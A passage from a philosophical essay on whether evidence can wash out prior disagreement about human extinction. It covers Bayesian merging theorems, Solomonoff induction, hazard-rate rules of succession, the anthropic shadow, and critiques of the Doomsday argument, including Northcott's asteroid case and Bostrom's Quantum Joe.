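The theorem's weakness is that it covers only a set of values with a total probability of 1 under the prior, and that set can be very small. If a reasoner is certain from the start that the coin is fair, the theorem still applies, but the set contains only that one value, and the reasoner will never discover any other. Miller thinks this criticism misses the point, because a sensible prior makes the set very large. If θ consists of finitely many numbers and the prior gives some weight to every region of possible values, the exceptions have zero volume. He accepts, though, that the theorem can't guarantee success for any particular value. When describing the world takes infinitely many numbers, the exceptions can be numerous even for a prior that looks reasonable.

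This problem does not arise for a list of separate hypotheses that each have a prior probability above zero, because none of them can belong to a set of exceptions whose total probability is zero. Evidence would then eventually outweigh any starting prior between 0 and 1 for the dangerous and safe worlds, provided that the two worlds imply different observations and that the observations continue indefinitely.

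### Blackwell and Dubins on agreement

Doob's theorem assumes that observations are independent draws from a fixed distribution, as coin tosses are, but history doesn't look much like that. In 1962 the statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a result about agreement between people that doesn't need this assumption. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarises it as the claim that all rational agents who are "not too opinionated" will agree given enough common data.

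The exact version concerns two people who watch the same endless series of observations. Ann's prior P and Bob's prior Q give probabilities to every event that the series could involve. After n observations, let d_n be the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event in the rest of the series. The condition is that Ann doesn't rule out anything Bob considers possible:

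if P(A) = 0, then Q(A) = 0, for every event A

Mathematicians call this absolute continuity of Q with respect to P. If it holds, Bob assigns probability 1 to d_n approaching zero. For Ann to do the same, Bob must not rule out anything she considers possible. If Q is also the true distribution of the data, the theorem implies that Ann's forecasts become accurate.

This is a very strong form of agreement, because d_n covers events arbitrarily far in the future as well as the next observation. It can also take many observations to reach. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* simulates two people watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One initially expects heads about 11% of the time and the other about 89%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are roughly 63.5% and 64.7%. But d_n has only fallen from 0.99 to 0.23, so their probabilities for some event in the coin's future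 still differ by 23 percentage points. By QuantEcon's approximation, d_n shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tosses, so reducing it to 0.01 would take about 340,000 tosses.

The two people in this simulation come to agree because both spread their beliefs smoothly over all possible biases, and a theorem shows that such beliefs concentrate around the observed frequency. The theorem of Blackwell and Dubins strictly doesn't apply here, because smoothly spread beliefs give zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%. A reasoner who gives the exact truth zero probability can therefore still approach it, if they give some weight to hypotheses very close to it.

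When the two priors have nothing in common, the forecasts don't merge at all. If Ann is certain that a coin lands heads two-thirds of the time and Bob is certain that it is fair, no number of tosses will change either opinion. Each is sure of a long-run frequency that the other considers impossible, and d_n stays at 1 forever. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997) argues that such cases are typical. If we draw two people's priors at random, on a very broad definition of "random", the probability that their forecasts will merge is zero, even for the next observation alone. This undermines any claim that agreement follows from rationality alone. It threatens the view about extinction less, because real people don't draw their priors at random, and they share a great deal of biology, language and scientific practice. But a defender of the view has to rely on that common ground.

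People can also agree completely on what data to expect while disagreeing about what produces it. Suppose a friend tosses a coin out of sight and reports a thousand heads in a row. Ann thinks a two-headed coin is twice as likely as a friend who reports only the heads, and Bob thinks the opposite. They both expect the next report to be heads, so their forecasts have merged, as the theorem implies. But more reports of heads will never change the odds that Ann and Bob give to the two explanations, because both explanations predict those reports equally well.

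### Solomonoff's bound on total error

Neither theorem gives a general answer to how much data a reasoner needs. Solomonoff does so for a reasoner who uses the universal prior. Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, restates a result he had published in 1978. The reasoner watches a series of zeros and ones and gives a probability for each before seeing it. Some process generates the series according to rules that a computer program could describe, possibly with an element of chance. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program. At each step, take the difference between the reasoner's probability and the true one, and square it. The expected total over the whole series, however long it runs, has a limit of roughly:

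½ × K × ln 2 ≈ 0.35 K

This is because the universal prior gives the true program a starting weight of about 2 to the power −K, so the reasoner's probability for the data as a whole can never fall more than about K bits below the true program's. Every inaccurate forecast widens this gap on average, and once the gap reaches about K bits, the reasoner's later forecasts can contain almost no further error.

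If K is 1,000, the total is about 350. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the reasoner should expect to make at most about 35,000 forecasts that are wrong by 0.1 or more, even in an endless series.

A prior that gives the true program ten bits less weight raises the bound by about 3.5, which allows about 350 extra forecasts that are wrong by 0.1. This is close to the 344 tosses needed to gain 10 bits of evidence about the biased coin, because a reasoner who treats the 60% coin as fair is also wrong by 0.1 at every toss, and each toss gives about 0.029 bits of evidence against that opinion.

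Solomonoff treats a researcher's background knowledge as part of the choice of universal computer. A computer with short codes for useful concepts shortens the true program, which reduces K and therefore the number of errors. On this account, two people with different universal priors disagree about K by a fixed number of bits, and the one with the worse prior makes a limited number of extra errors. I know of no better support for the claim that such disputes fade with experience.

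Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* explains the guarantee by pointing out that the mixture includes every computable way of making predictions. It therefore contains an exact copy of you, though with a very low starting weight because you are so complicated. Over a long enough series, the reasoner can't do much worse than you would.

The bound assumes that a program could describe the source of the data, and nobody knows whether this is true of the universe. It also limits only the total error, so the errors can occur at any time. Solomonoff considers someone who asks the system algebra questions until its answers are very accurate, then switches to linguistics. The accuracy won't carry over. He explains that a source able to answer both kinds of question has a much longer description than one that answers only algebra questions, so K is larger and the bound allows a new set of errors.

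In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described another idealised reasoner, the logical inductor, which also gives probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved. Its guarantees likewise hold in the limit.

### What the view needs in the case of extinction

These results apply to extinction only if the starting prior gives some weight to the truth, or at least to hypotheses very close to it. This is the easiest condition to meet. Hardly anyone thinks early extinction is impossible or certain, and a powerful inductor with the universal prior gives some weight to every computable history, short or long. The weight may be very small, but by the arithmetic of handicaps, this alone is not a serious obstacle.

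The argument also requires the errors to fall on predictions other than extinction. A reasoner could forecast the weather, elections and the orbits of asteroids almost perfectly and still be badly wrong about extinction, just as Solomonoff's system could do well at algebra and badly at linguistics. Being completely wrong about a single event adds at most 1 to the total squared error, and the limit on that total is about 350 if K is 1,000. A defender of the view therefore needs a reason to think that success with ordinary predictions carries over to extinction. The best candidate is that the same facts determine both. For instance, what a reasoner learns about viruses from ordinary outbreaks also bears on how deadly an engineered virus could be.

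A further difficulty is that the theorems of Doob and of Blackwell and Dubins describe what happens as data accumulate without end. Humanity needs a reliable estimate while it can still act on it, and extinction would stop the observations. The relevant comparison is between the bits of evidence available now, after allowing for overlap between sources, and the difference between the disputed priors.

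The most important condition for the prior to stop mattering is that the short and long futures give different probabilities to something people can observe before the short one would end. A world in which humanity ends after 200 billion births and one in which it reaches 200 trillion could look identical until the 200 billionth birth. If they do, every observation before then favors neither hypothesis, and two people who started with different odds will keep them however much they learn.

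## What survival so far can show about future extinction

Suppose that on one hypothesis humanity survives the next century, and that on another the past is exactly the same but humanity dies out in 2100. The likelihood ratio on all past data is 1, so a reasoner who started with odds of 1 to 100 on the second hypothesis still has odds of 1 to 100 today. This is as true of a powerful inductor as of anyone else. (Under SSA, birth rank is an exception, because it favours the smaller total even here.)

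Nelson Goodman's "grue" problem raises the same difficulty. In a common version, somebody claims that emeralds are green until 2100 and blue afterwards. Past evidence supports this claim just as well as the claim that emeralds stay green, so *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) lists the problem among those facing any theory of induction. People who expect green emeralds in 2101 do so because they found the rival claim far-fetched to begin with. Likewise, the data so far give no reason to reject the hypothesis that humanity survives until 2100 and then goes extinct.

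### The cost of a stopping date

The universal prior gives a hypothesis less weight the longer its program is. A program that runs the laws of nature can be made to describe a history that ends at time t by adding an instruction to stop and the value of t. The prior penalizes the new program only for these extra bits. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives a general limit on how many bits it takes to state a whole number n, which is roughly log₂ n plus a much smaller term.

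Suppose the program counts centuries from the origin of our species, about 200,000 years ago. The next century is number 2,001, which takes 17 bits in the code that took 47 bits for a birth rank of 100 billion. If the instruction to stop takes c bits, the history that ends in the next century has prior odds of 1 to 2^(17 + c) against the one that continues. Even if c were zero, the odds would be about 1 to 131,000. A program that counts days needs 35 bits to pick out one day, but it could stop on any of about 36,500 days in the century, so the total penalty for stopping in that century is about 20 bits, plus c.

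These seemingly reassuring odds come entirely from the coding. A date that is short to write in binary takes fewer bits than its neighbours, so extinction on that date is assigned a higher probability, though nobody thinks the date more dangerous. On a universal computer with a shorter code for stopping, the extra code needed for extinction might be ten bits shorter, which would make extinction in the next century about 1,000 times more probable. Experience would eventually make a ten-bit disagreement about the weather harmless, but it can't resolve this one before extinction because the two programs produce identical data until then.

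Solomonoff's limit on total error already allows for a single mistake about extinction, and adding a stopping date raises the limit. In Hutter's version, for a deterministic series, the probability that the reasoner gives to wrong predictions adds up to at most 0.69K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the series. If history ends in century 2,001, stating that fact adds at least 17 bits to K, which raises the limit by about 12. A reasoner who considered survival practically certain until the last moment would add only 1 to the total error.

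### Hazard rates

The best reply to the argument so far is that almost no one who worries about extinction is thinking only of a date when it will happen. They expect something to cause it, and most causes have other effects. Asteroids too small to kill everyone leave craters, and smaller eruptions leave ash. Hypotheses about such causes imply a hazard rate, the probability of extinction in each century, and the past is more probable under some hazard rates than others.

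Surviving one century is barely more probable at a natural hazard rate of 0.01% per century than at 1%, so it provides only 0.014 bits of evidence for the lower rate. Surviving 2,000 centuries provides about 29 bits. Someone who started out a million to one in favour of the higher rate would then favour the lower one by about 440 to 1. This is how defenders of washing out describe evidence overcoming a prior. However, the same 2,000 centuries provide only 2.6 bits in favour of 0.01% over 0.1%, so they would not overturn a strong prior opinion about rates this low.

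*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) describes a similar calculation by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall. They found that surviving for 200,000 years is a million times more likely if the natural extinction rate is 1 in 100 million per year than if it is 7 in 100,000 per year.

Instead of comparing two rates, one can spread a prior over all of them. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every rate as equally probable, which leads to his rule of succession:

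1. At a hazard rate of h, the probability of surviving n centuries is (1 − h)ⁿ.
2. The average of this over all values of h from 0 to 1 is 1/(n + 1).
3. For n + 1 centuries, the average is 1/(n + 2).
4. Dividing the second average by the first gives the probability of surviving one more century after n, which is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The probability of extinction in that century is therefore 1/(n + 2).

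Laplace applied the rule to the sunrise. Hutter recounts that Laplace believed the sun had risen for 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, and put the chance that it would not rise the next day at 1 in 1,826,215.

The rule changes with the prior. Harold Jeffreys, a British statistician, proposed a prior that gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. Hutter also considers one that puts half its weight on a rate of exactly zero and spreads the rest evenly over the other rates.

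| Prior on the hazard rate | Chance of extinction in the next century | After 1 century | After 2,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 1/(n + 2) | 33% | 0.05% |
| Jeffreys | 1/(2n + 2) | 25% | 0.025% |
| Half the weight on zero | 1/(n + 2)² | 11% | 0.000025% |

After 2,000 centuries, all three figures are below 0.1%, so the choice of prior hardly matters for most purposes. The relative differences between the figures haven't shrunk, however. Laplace's figure is still about twice Jeffreys's and is 2,000 times the third.

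The first column of results is for a new technological regime, such as the period since the invention of nuclear weapons, rounded up to a century. Earlier centuries don't count towards n here because nuclear war wasn't possible then. The choice of prior changes the estimated chance of extinction in the next century from 11% to 33%. The choice of time unit also matters because, as Hutter notes, a prior that is uniform over one description of a quantity is usually not uniform over another. If Laplace had treated every *annual* rate as equally probable, his rule would give a 50% chance of extinction in the next century after a century of survival, instead of 33%. After 200,000 years of survival, both versions give 0.05%.

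The 33% figure is based only on survival, and one century of survival is very weak evidence, so it is not a reliable estimate of the danger from nuclear weapons. In the earlier example of a dangerous world with a 20% risk per century and a safe one with a 1% risk, surviving a century provides only 0.3 bits of evidence for the safe world. Reaching 20 bits would take about 65 centuries of survival.

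### The anthropic shadow

Some writers argue that survival isn't evidence of safety, because nobody could have observed the alternative. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Max Tegmark and Bostrom argue that any observer must find that their own species has survived so far. They add that if intelligent observers take at least 4.6 billion years to appear, Earth's survival for that long doesn't rule out most places like ours being sterilised every thousand years. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom used the term "anthropic shadow" for the histories that nobody could observe. For events certain to kill everyone, they wrote in 2010, "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

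People often apply this reasoning to the Cold War. If a nuclear war had killed everyone in the 1960s, nobody would be here to notice, so our being here supposedly can't show that the danger was small. In an online discussion, one participant tested this with a simple model. The Cold War carries either a high risk of extinction, 99%, or a low one, 10%, and the two are equally probable at the start. A billion people live before it, and another billion live after it if humanity survives. Using SSA with everyone in the reference class:

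1. If the risk is high, humanity survives with a probability of 1%, and half of all people then live after the Cold War. The probability of being one of those people is 0.5%.
2. If the risk is low, the same calculation gives 90% × 1/2, or 45%.
3. The likelihood ratio is 90 in favour of low risk, so the probability of high risk falls from 50% to 1.1%.

SIA also gives 1.1%. In the full model, which includes worlds without a Cold War that our evidence rules out, SIA starts with a lower probability of high risk, about 44%, because extinction leaves fewer people. Survival therefore changes that probability less. The two rules agree in the end because every world that fits the evidence contains two billion people.

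A variant of Russian roulette from another online discussion makes the same point without any rule of self-location. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive, then have to play again. Players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, compared with only about once in 1,000 for players who switch. But someone who thinks surviving the first round is no evidence of which gun they have should be indifferent between keeping it and switching.

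Choosing the right reference class can remove the Cold War update. Suppose there are a hundred planets like ours, of which 99 destroy themselves if the risk is high and ten do if it is low. If the class contains only people who live after the Cold War on their planet, the probability of finding yourself among survivors is 1 whether the risk is high or low, so the probability of high risk stays at 50%. If the class includes everyone, one observer in 101 lives after the Cold War when the risk is high, compared with 90 in 190 when it is low, so the probability of high risk falls to about 2%.

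The participant who proposed the Cold War model found the narrower reference class odd, because someone who uses it ignores the wars humanity has already survived but would treat survival of the next one as evidence. Simpson rejects classes of this kind, which start at a nearby landmark. Bostrom's view that the choice of class is partly subjective might allow it, but only if someone really sees that class as the group they belong to.

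The economist Philip Trammell uses a smaller example to separate the shadow from the Doomsday shift. A planet lasts for at most two periods, and it is equally likely to face a 50% risk of extinction after the first period or no risk. During the first period, the probability of the risky hypothesis is 1/2 under SIA. It is 3/5 under SSA, because the first period contains a larger share of observers if there may not be a second. This difference is a small Doomsday shift. In the second period, both rules give 1/3. Survival therefore lowers the probability more under SSA than under SIA, which is the opposite of a shadow.

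If a third period were possible, some of the Doomsday shift would remain during the second. But Trammell argues that people should update on a long run without catastrophe as they would on a long run without rain. Not updating at all would require a rule that first picks a time at random and then picks a world where somebody is alive at that time, and he doubts that anyone defends such a rule.

### Catastrophes that leave survivors

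A more careful form of the shadow argument concerns catastrophes that don't always kill everyone. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) uses a simple model in which a catastrophe happens with probability P and humanity survives it with probability Q, and concludes that we tend to underestimate the true risk. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom later used an example with P = 0.5 in each period and Q = 0.1. In histories where humanity survives, catastrophes happen in only about one period in 11, because humanity usually dies out in histories with more of them. They concluded that the true probability is 5.5 times the estimate based on the surviving histories.

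Thomas accepts that survivors of a world with P = 0.5 will usually find a frequency of 1 in 11. He denies that someone who finds a frequency of 1 in 11 should therefore believe that P is 0.5. To illustrate with numbers, suppose that supervolcanoes have erupted before ten of the last 110 generations and that no eruption killed everyone. The evidence bears on P = 1/2 and P = 1/11 in two ways:

- Surviving for 110 generations favours P = 1/11 by 81.3 bits, since with eruptions before every second generation, humanity would almost certainly have died out.
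- Given survival, finding as many as ten eruptions favours P = 1/2 by 19.7 bits. Survivors of a world where P is 1/11 would typically find only one.

On net, this is about 62 bits of evidence for P = 1/11. Ten heads in 110 tosses would give exactly the same evidence about a coin. Thomas thinks that writers on the anthropic shadow count the second effect and overlook the first, much as people misread a medical test when they forget how common the disease is.

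He compares this with a study of ten centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence for the diet if the researcher looked only for centenarians. If the researcher had instead picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence. Whether our survival resembles the first study or the second depends on whether we could have learned something about the risk from it, and Thomas argues that we could.

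His main argument for this compares two people, Jack and Jill. Jack is the latest person in a long line on Earth, where eruptions can be fatal. Jill lives on Mars, where eruptions never happen, and she would have existed whatever happened on Earth. Jill can treat Earth's record like a series of coin tosses and conclude that P is close to the observed frequency. Jack has the same record, and the only extra thing he knows is that he is Jack. Since there is one Jack and one Jill whatever the value of P, this gives him no reason to disagree with her.

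A defender of SSA could object to the step about Jill. Fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, so if she counts herself among everyone, learning that she is Jill favours hypotheses with fewer people. Thomas replies that ordinary reasoning about known chances shouldn't depend on what someone would believe if they had forgotten who they were. Many people will find this convincing, but it amounts to rejecting the Doomsday argument. Those who accept that argument will apply a birth-rank factor on top of the evidence from the record, but they still have no reason to think the record itself is biased.

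Snyder-Beattie and his colleagues worried about another form of bias. If a species needs a very long time to become able to study its own history, any species that can do so will find a long, safe past. In the extreme case where this takes 200,000 years and we have only just managed it, our survival gives no evidence about the extinction rate under their corrected calculation. Thomas answers that the correction assumes humans lasted long enough to become observers, even though lasting that long is itself strong evidence of a low rate. Including that evidence restores the original ratio of a million to one.

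Tegmark and Bostrom tried to avoid the bias by using the date Earth formed instead of its survival. They concluded with 95% confidence that events able to destroy whole regions of space occur at most once every 2.5 billion years on average. Thomas calculates that counting the 13.7 billion years without such an event raises this minimum average interval to about 4.5 billion years. In his view, the correction discarded good evidence and so made their estimate less precise.

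### A universal inductor that keeps surviving

*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proves a related result about AIXI, an idealised agent that uses Solomonoff's prior to predict the results of its actions and chooses actions to maximise its reward. The paper compares a dangerous environment with a safe copy, identical except that nothing in it can kill the agent. Each time the agent survives a risk, its odds shift towards the safe copy. Its estimated probability of dying at the next step approaches zero, whatever the true risk.

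Martin and colleagues call this counterintuitive and attribute it to an observation selection effect, since the agent can never observe its own death, the one event that would favour the dangerous environment. But few agents survive many real dangers. If the dangerous environment carries a 10% risk of death per step, surviving 100 steps gives about 15 bits of evidence for the safe environment, because only about one agent in 38,000 would survive that long in the dangerous one. If equal numbers of agents started in each environment, nearly all the survivors would be in the safe one. It would be reasonable for survivors to be confident that they were safe, although a few would be badly wrong.

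The proof covers only the actions the agent takes. In one example, one of the possible actions amounts to jumping off a cliff. An agent that never jumps gets no evidence about whether jumping would kill it, however long it lives, so its odds on that question don't change.

### Where the prior still matters

Humanity has survived exposure to asteroids and supervolcanoes throughout its existence, so the prior hardly affects estimates of the extinction risk from such hazards over the next century. This reasoning assumes that the rate has stayed roughly the same, which is reasonable for asteroids. It doesn't apply to hazards that humanity has only just begun to face or has never faced.

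Nuclear war is an intermediate case. Crises and false alarms happen often enough for people to learn something about their frequency. But while Jack, in Thomas's example, already knows the probability that an eruption will be fatal, nobody knows the corresponding probability for a full-scale nuclear war, and there has been no such war to learn it from. A rule of succession with n = 0 returns the average of the prior, so any estimate has to come from models of fire, climate and food supply. The lack of a long record is also one reason people such as MacAskill and Ord can agree about the past but disagree about how unusual our century is.

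Some hazards arise only once. Before the heavy-ion collider at Brookhaven began operating, people feared that it might create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. No number of safe years without the machine could show directly that switching it on was safe. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. If the two kinds of collision are alike in the ways that matter, n is enormous, and if they are not, it is zero. What remains of the prior is the probability that the machine's collisions differ from natural ones in some dangerous way, which physical theory can reduce but our long survival can't.

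Beliefs about very large values of N should also depend mostly on the prior. At 140 million births a year, humanity would take about 1.4 million more years to reach 200 trillion births, the larger of Bostrom's two totals. Suppose only natural hazards matter and their rate never changes. After 2,000 centuries of survival, the chance of lasting another 1.4 million years is about 12% with Laplace's prior, 35% with Jeffreys's and over 99.9% with the prior that gives half its weight to zero risk. With Laplace's prior, the chance of lasting more than Z centuries in total is about n/Z, where n is the number of centuries survived so far. SSA and the vague prior gave the same formula for births, but this calculation doesn't use self-sampling.

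These three estimates use the same survival record and differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point for the next century. They diverge over a million years because estimates over that span depend on the prior probability of extremely low hazard rates. Two thousand centuries of survival can't distinguish a rate of zero from one in ten million per century. They also can't show whether the rate will stay constant once humanity has new technologies or has settled other planets.

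## Whether direct evidence of risk overrides the birth-rank shift

Suppose scientists study every hazard until everyone agrees that humanity has a 5% chance of ending early, whatever prior they started with. Someone who accepts SSA would still multiply those odds by the birth-rank factor. Critics find this hard to accept because they think a figure based on so much evidence should be final.

### What more evidence can do to the factor

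In odds form, the calculation has three terms:

odds of an early end = starting odds × likelihood ratio of the evidence about risks × birth-rank factor

The order of multiplication doesn't matter. Ten more years of asteroid research can change the second term but not the third.

The table below applies a factor of 1,000 to three ordinary estimates.

| Odds of an early end, before birth rank | Probability | Odds after birth rank | Probability |
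|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 to 10^9 | one in a billion | 1 to 10^6 | one in a million |

The odds rise by the same factor in every row. In the last row this hardly matters for most purposes, because one in a million is still very small. In the middle row, SSA raises the probability of an early end from 0.1% to 50%, so even evidence strong enough to have lowered it from 50% to 0.1% doesn't make birth rank irrelevant. The change is largest in percentage points when the odds start at about 1 to 32, where 3% becomes 97%. A person who started at even odds would need about 20 bits of evidence for a long future to finish at 0.1%, ten to offset the factor and ten more to lower the probability from 50% to 0.1%.

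The factor is also redundant if the ordinary estimate already takes birth rank into account. Dieks (2007) argues along these lines that forgetting what year it is should drastically change your probability of an early end, and learning the year again should change it back. On this view, the Doomsday argument concerns only such changes, and the actual probabilities rest only on experience. Someone who estimated 5% while knowing the date would then count the date twice by multiplying the odds by 1,000.

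### Northcott's asteroid

In *A dilemma for the Doomsday Argument* (2016), the philosopher Robert Northcott proposes a hypothetical test case in which the evidence about risk is very strong. Astronomers discover a large asteroid a few days from Earth and calculate a 0.5 probability that it will hit. No expert disputes the figure. An impact would kill everyone, and nobody can prevent it.

Northcott calls extinction within those few days "Doom-Now". Its probability is now just over 0.5, because there is a tiny chance that something else kills everyone first. What you believed last week about the risk of extinction makes no difference. Northcott says the asteroid observations "trump" anything the Doomsday argument might add, and he presents its defenders with a dilemma.

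If the Doomsday argument changes the astronomers' 0.5 probability that the asteroid will hit Earth, Northcott thinks it must lower it, because the argument leads us to expect a future much longer than a few days. But the argument would not change the probability for a second asteroid with a 0.5 chance of hitting Mars, so people would have to make different predictions about two collisions with identical physical evidence. He then replaces the asteroid with a quantum event that has two equally probable results, one of which destroys the Earth. Changing the 0.5 probability would then contradict a well-confirmed law of physics, which Northcott describes as believing in miracles.

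Defenders might say instead that the argument leaves the figure alone. They could treat it as giving Doom-Now a very low prior probability and then update on the asteroid:

probability of Doom-Now = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × prior probability of Doom-Now ≈ 0.5

The first part of the sum covers an impact, and the second covers a miss followed by extinction from some other cause. This agrees with the astronomers, but Northcott replies that the Doomsday argument is then irrelevant, since it was interesting only because it made people revise evidence-based estimates.

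To work out which answer defenders should give, Northcott treats the astronomers and the Doomsday argument as two sources that estimate the same probability. Statisticians often combine such estimates by weighting each one by the inverse of its variance, so that the more precise estimate counts for more. He gives two examples with invented numbers:

| Astronomers' estimate | Doomsday estimate | Weighted average |
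|---|---|---|
| 0.5, standard deviation 0.001 | 0.001, standard deviation 0.001 | about 0.25 |
| 0.5, standard deviation 0.001 | 0.001, standard deviation 0.1 | about 0.49995 |

He considers the second example more realistic, since the Doomsday estimate depends on disputed choices such as the reference class and future population growth. But he thinks the right answer is exactly 0.5 in both cases, and he uses the averages only to show whether a defender contradicts the astronomers or adds nothing to what they say.

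Northcott then extends the objection to less precise evidence. If you estimate a coin's bias from 10 tosses instead of 100, you are less sure of the estimate, but you have no better reason to change it. He concludes that we should also leave our much vaguer estimates of when humanity will end unchanged.

Northcott leaves defenders one option, which is to use the Doomsday argument to set a prior before considering any evidence about the world, instead of using it to correct an estimate afterwards. He grants that both orders give the same numbers, but thinks that only the correction conflicts with scientific practice. Even as a prior, the argument can matter only if the probability based on evidence is uncertain and everything we know about evolution, asteroids, war and space travel has not already overwhelmed the prior. Northcott suspects that this knowledge has overwhelmed it, though he admits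 that this is difficult to prove.

### Birth rank makes an impact more probable

Northcott gets the direction of the shift wrong. Suppose that 60 billion people will ever have lived if the asteroid hits, and 10 trillion if it misses. Under SSA, a birth rank of about 60 billion is about 167 times as probable if the asteroid hits as if it misses. This raises the odds of an impact from 1:1 to 167:1, and its probability from 0.5 to about 0.994.

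The size of the shift depends on what would happen after a miss. If a miss were equally likely to lead to a total of 100 billion or 10 trillion people, the average probability of your birth rank after a miss would be about 1 in 200 billion. The probability after a hit is only 3.3 times as high, so the probability of an impact would rise to about 0.77. The shift can never lower the probability of an impact, because SSA always favours the smallest total that is still possible.

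Northcott expects a fall because the average total implied by the argument is much larger than 60 billion, even though 60 billion is the most likely total. That may be true, but it doesn't show which way birth rank moved the probabilities. About 1.9 million people are born every five days. Under the vague prior between 60 billion and 200 trillion people, the chance that humanity ends within the next five days is 0.0004% before accounting for birth rank and 0.003% afterwards. Birth rank makes the chance eight times higher, though it remains tiny because the prior covers so many larger totals.

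Correcting the direction strengthens his complaint about counterintuitive results. People who accept SSA would be almost certain that the asteroid will hit the Earth, while giving an identical asteroid an even chance of hitting Mars. If astronomers had put the chance of impact at only 1%, multiplying the odds by 167 would raise it to 63%.

Northcott's analysis of when the argument matters fails once this correction is made. A weighted average always falls between the two estimates, so averaging 0.5 with any lower number can't produce 0.994. Birth rank supplies a likelihood ratio, which has no variance, so the astronomers' estimate can't outweigh it by being more precise. Northcott also objects that Leslie's calculations, in which a 1% risk of early doom rises to 50% or even 99%, assume that the two estimates are equally uncertain. But the calculations only require birth-rank factors of about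 99 and 9,800, which come from the sizes of the possible populations.

The shift is the same size whether or not the 0.5 is precise. Suppose the astronomers know only that the chance of impact is either 0.2 or 0.8, and consider these equally likely. The probability of impact is still 0.5, and the factor of 167 still raises it to 0.994. Some of the shift is now a change of opinion about the asteroid's course, since the probability that the chance is 0.8 rises from 50% to about 80%. But the average of the two chances, weighted by their new probabilities, is only 0.68, so someone who accepts SSA would still be more confident of an impact than their opinion of the asteroid's course would justify.

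The order of the evidence makes no difference to the result. Suppose you take your birth rank into account years before anyone sees an asteroid. You already assign 167 times as much probability to a history in which such an asteroid hits as to an otherwise similar one in which it misses. The sighting rules out all the histories with no asteroid, so your old opinion about Doom-Now becomes irrelevant, as Northcott says. But the sighting doesn't change the ratio between the remaining histories, so you end up at 0.994 again. The calculation that gave just over 0.5 assumed that the probability of a hit would still be 0.5 after birth rank had been taken into account, which is incompatible with SSA.

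### Knowing the chance and knowing the outcome

A story in Bostrom's Adam and Eve paper shows that even perfect statistics don't remove the shift. A serpent tells Eve that she needn't worry about becoming pregnant. If having a child would lead to a total of two billion people, SSA turns an even chance of pregnancy into about one in a billion. Bostrom lets Eve have data on a huge population biologically like her but outside her reference class. However firmly those data established the even chance, she would still have to ignore the risk under SSA.

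If a pregnancy test gives the wrong answer once in a thousand times, whether or not the woman is pregnant, a positive result would multiply Eve's odds of being pregnant by about 1,000, from one in a billion to one in a million. Three positive results with independent errors would bring her back to about even odds, and a fourth would make her nearly certain that she was pregnant.

Likewise, better measurements of the asteroid help to the extent that they show whether it will hit. If further observations raised the astronomers' probability of an impact from 0.5 to 0.75, they would triple the odds, and someone who accepts SSA would go from 167:1 to about 500:1. If the observations favored a miss by a billion to one, the factor of 167 would no longer matter. But observations that confirmed the 0.5 probability to ten decimal places would provide no evidence about whether the asteroid will hit.

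The mass of evidence that Northcott mentions may not have overwhelmed the birth-rank factor. Even if a thousand independent studies established that humanity has exactly a 5% chance of ending after 200 billion births, SSA would still raise that chance to 98%. Birth rank would be unimportant only if the studies showed that the chance was very close to 0 or 1.

Human decisions can make the factor much larger. In Bostrom's story, a world government called UN++ plans to build space colonies after each gamma-ray burst. Say astronomers give each of ten possible bursts a 90% chance of happening, and each burst would lead the government to multiply the total number of people by 1,000. Ordinarily the chance that no burst happens would be one in ten billion, but under SSA it would be about 91%. Defenders can partly reply that SSA also makes it extremely improbable that anyone will ever carry out such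 a plan, because either a series of very unlikely coincidences would follow or we would turn out to be among the first few members of an enormous population. But this reply doesn't help people decide what to believe if they do face the problem.

### Whether birth rank can overrule a known chance

The asteroid's 0.5 probability comes from imprecise measurements, so a defender of SSA could say that it only describes what astronomers don't know. Bostrom's case of Quantum Joe uses a more basic kind of probability, which comes from physics. Joe is the only observer in the universe so far. He builds a device that produces a random digit by a quantum process, and connects it to a copying machine. If the digit is zero, the machine will be destroyed and nobody else will ever live. Otherwise, it will make 10,000 copies of him. Joe knows that the chance of a zero is one in ten. Under SSA, his position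 as the first observer is 10,001 times as probable if the digit will be zero, so he should be 99.9% sure of a zero before he starts the device.

This seems to break the philosopher David Lewis's Principal Principle, which says that if you know the objective chance of an event, your credence in that event should equal the chance, unless you have "inadmissible" evidence. The usual example is information about the result itself. Someone who has seen a fair coin land tails shouldn't still give heads a probability of 1/2.

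Bostrom argues that Joe's birth rank is inadmissible too. Chances summarise objective patterns in the world and leave out facts about which person in it you are, so those facts may give you a reason to depart from the chances. Bradley (2007), in *Bayesianism and Self-Locating Beliefs*, defends the Doomsday argument in the same way. He thinks learning your birth rank can provide information about the future because the possible ranks are spread across time.

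This makes SSA consistent with the Principal Principle, but it doesn't give a separate reason to think Joe knows anything about the digit. The person who saw the coin has evidence that depended on how it landed, whereas Joe was going to be the first observer whatever the device produced, and would see the same things around him either way. His position counts as evidence only if he could have been one of the copies, and people who reject SSA dispute that he could have been. Bostrom concedes that Joe's second-guessing of quantum physics and the advice to Eve and Adam are "deeply counterintuitive". Such results are his main reason for preferring narrower reference classes.

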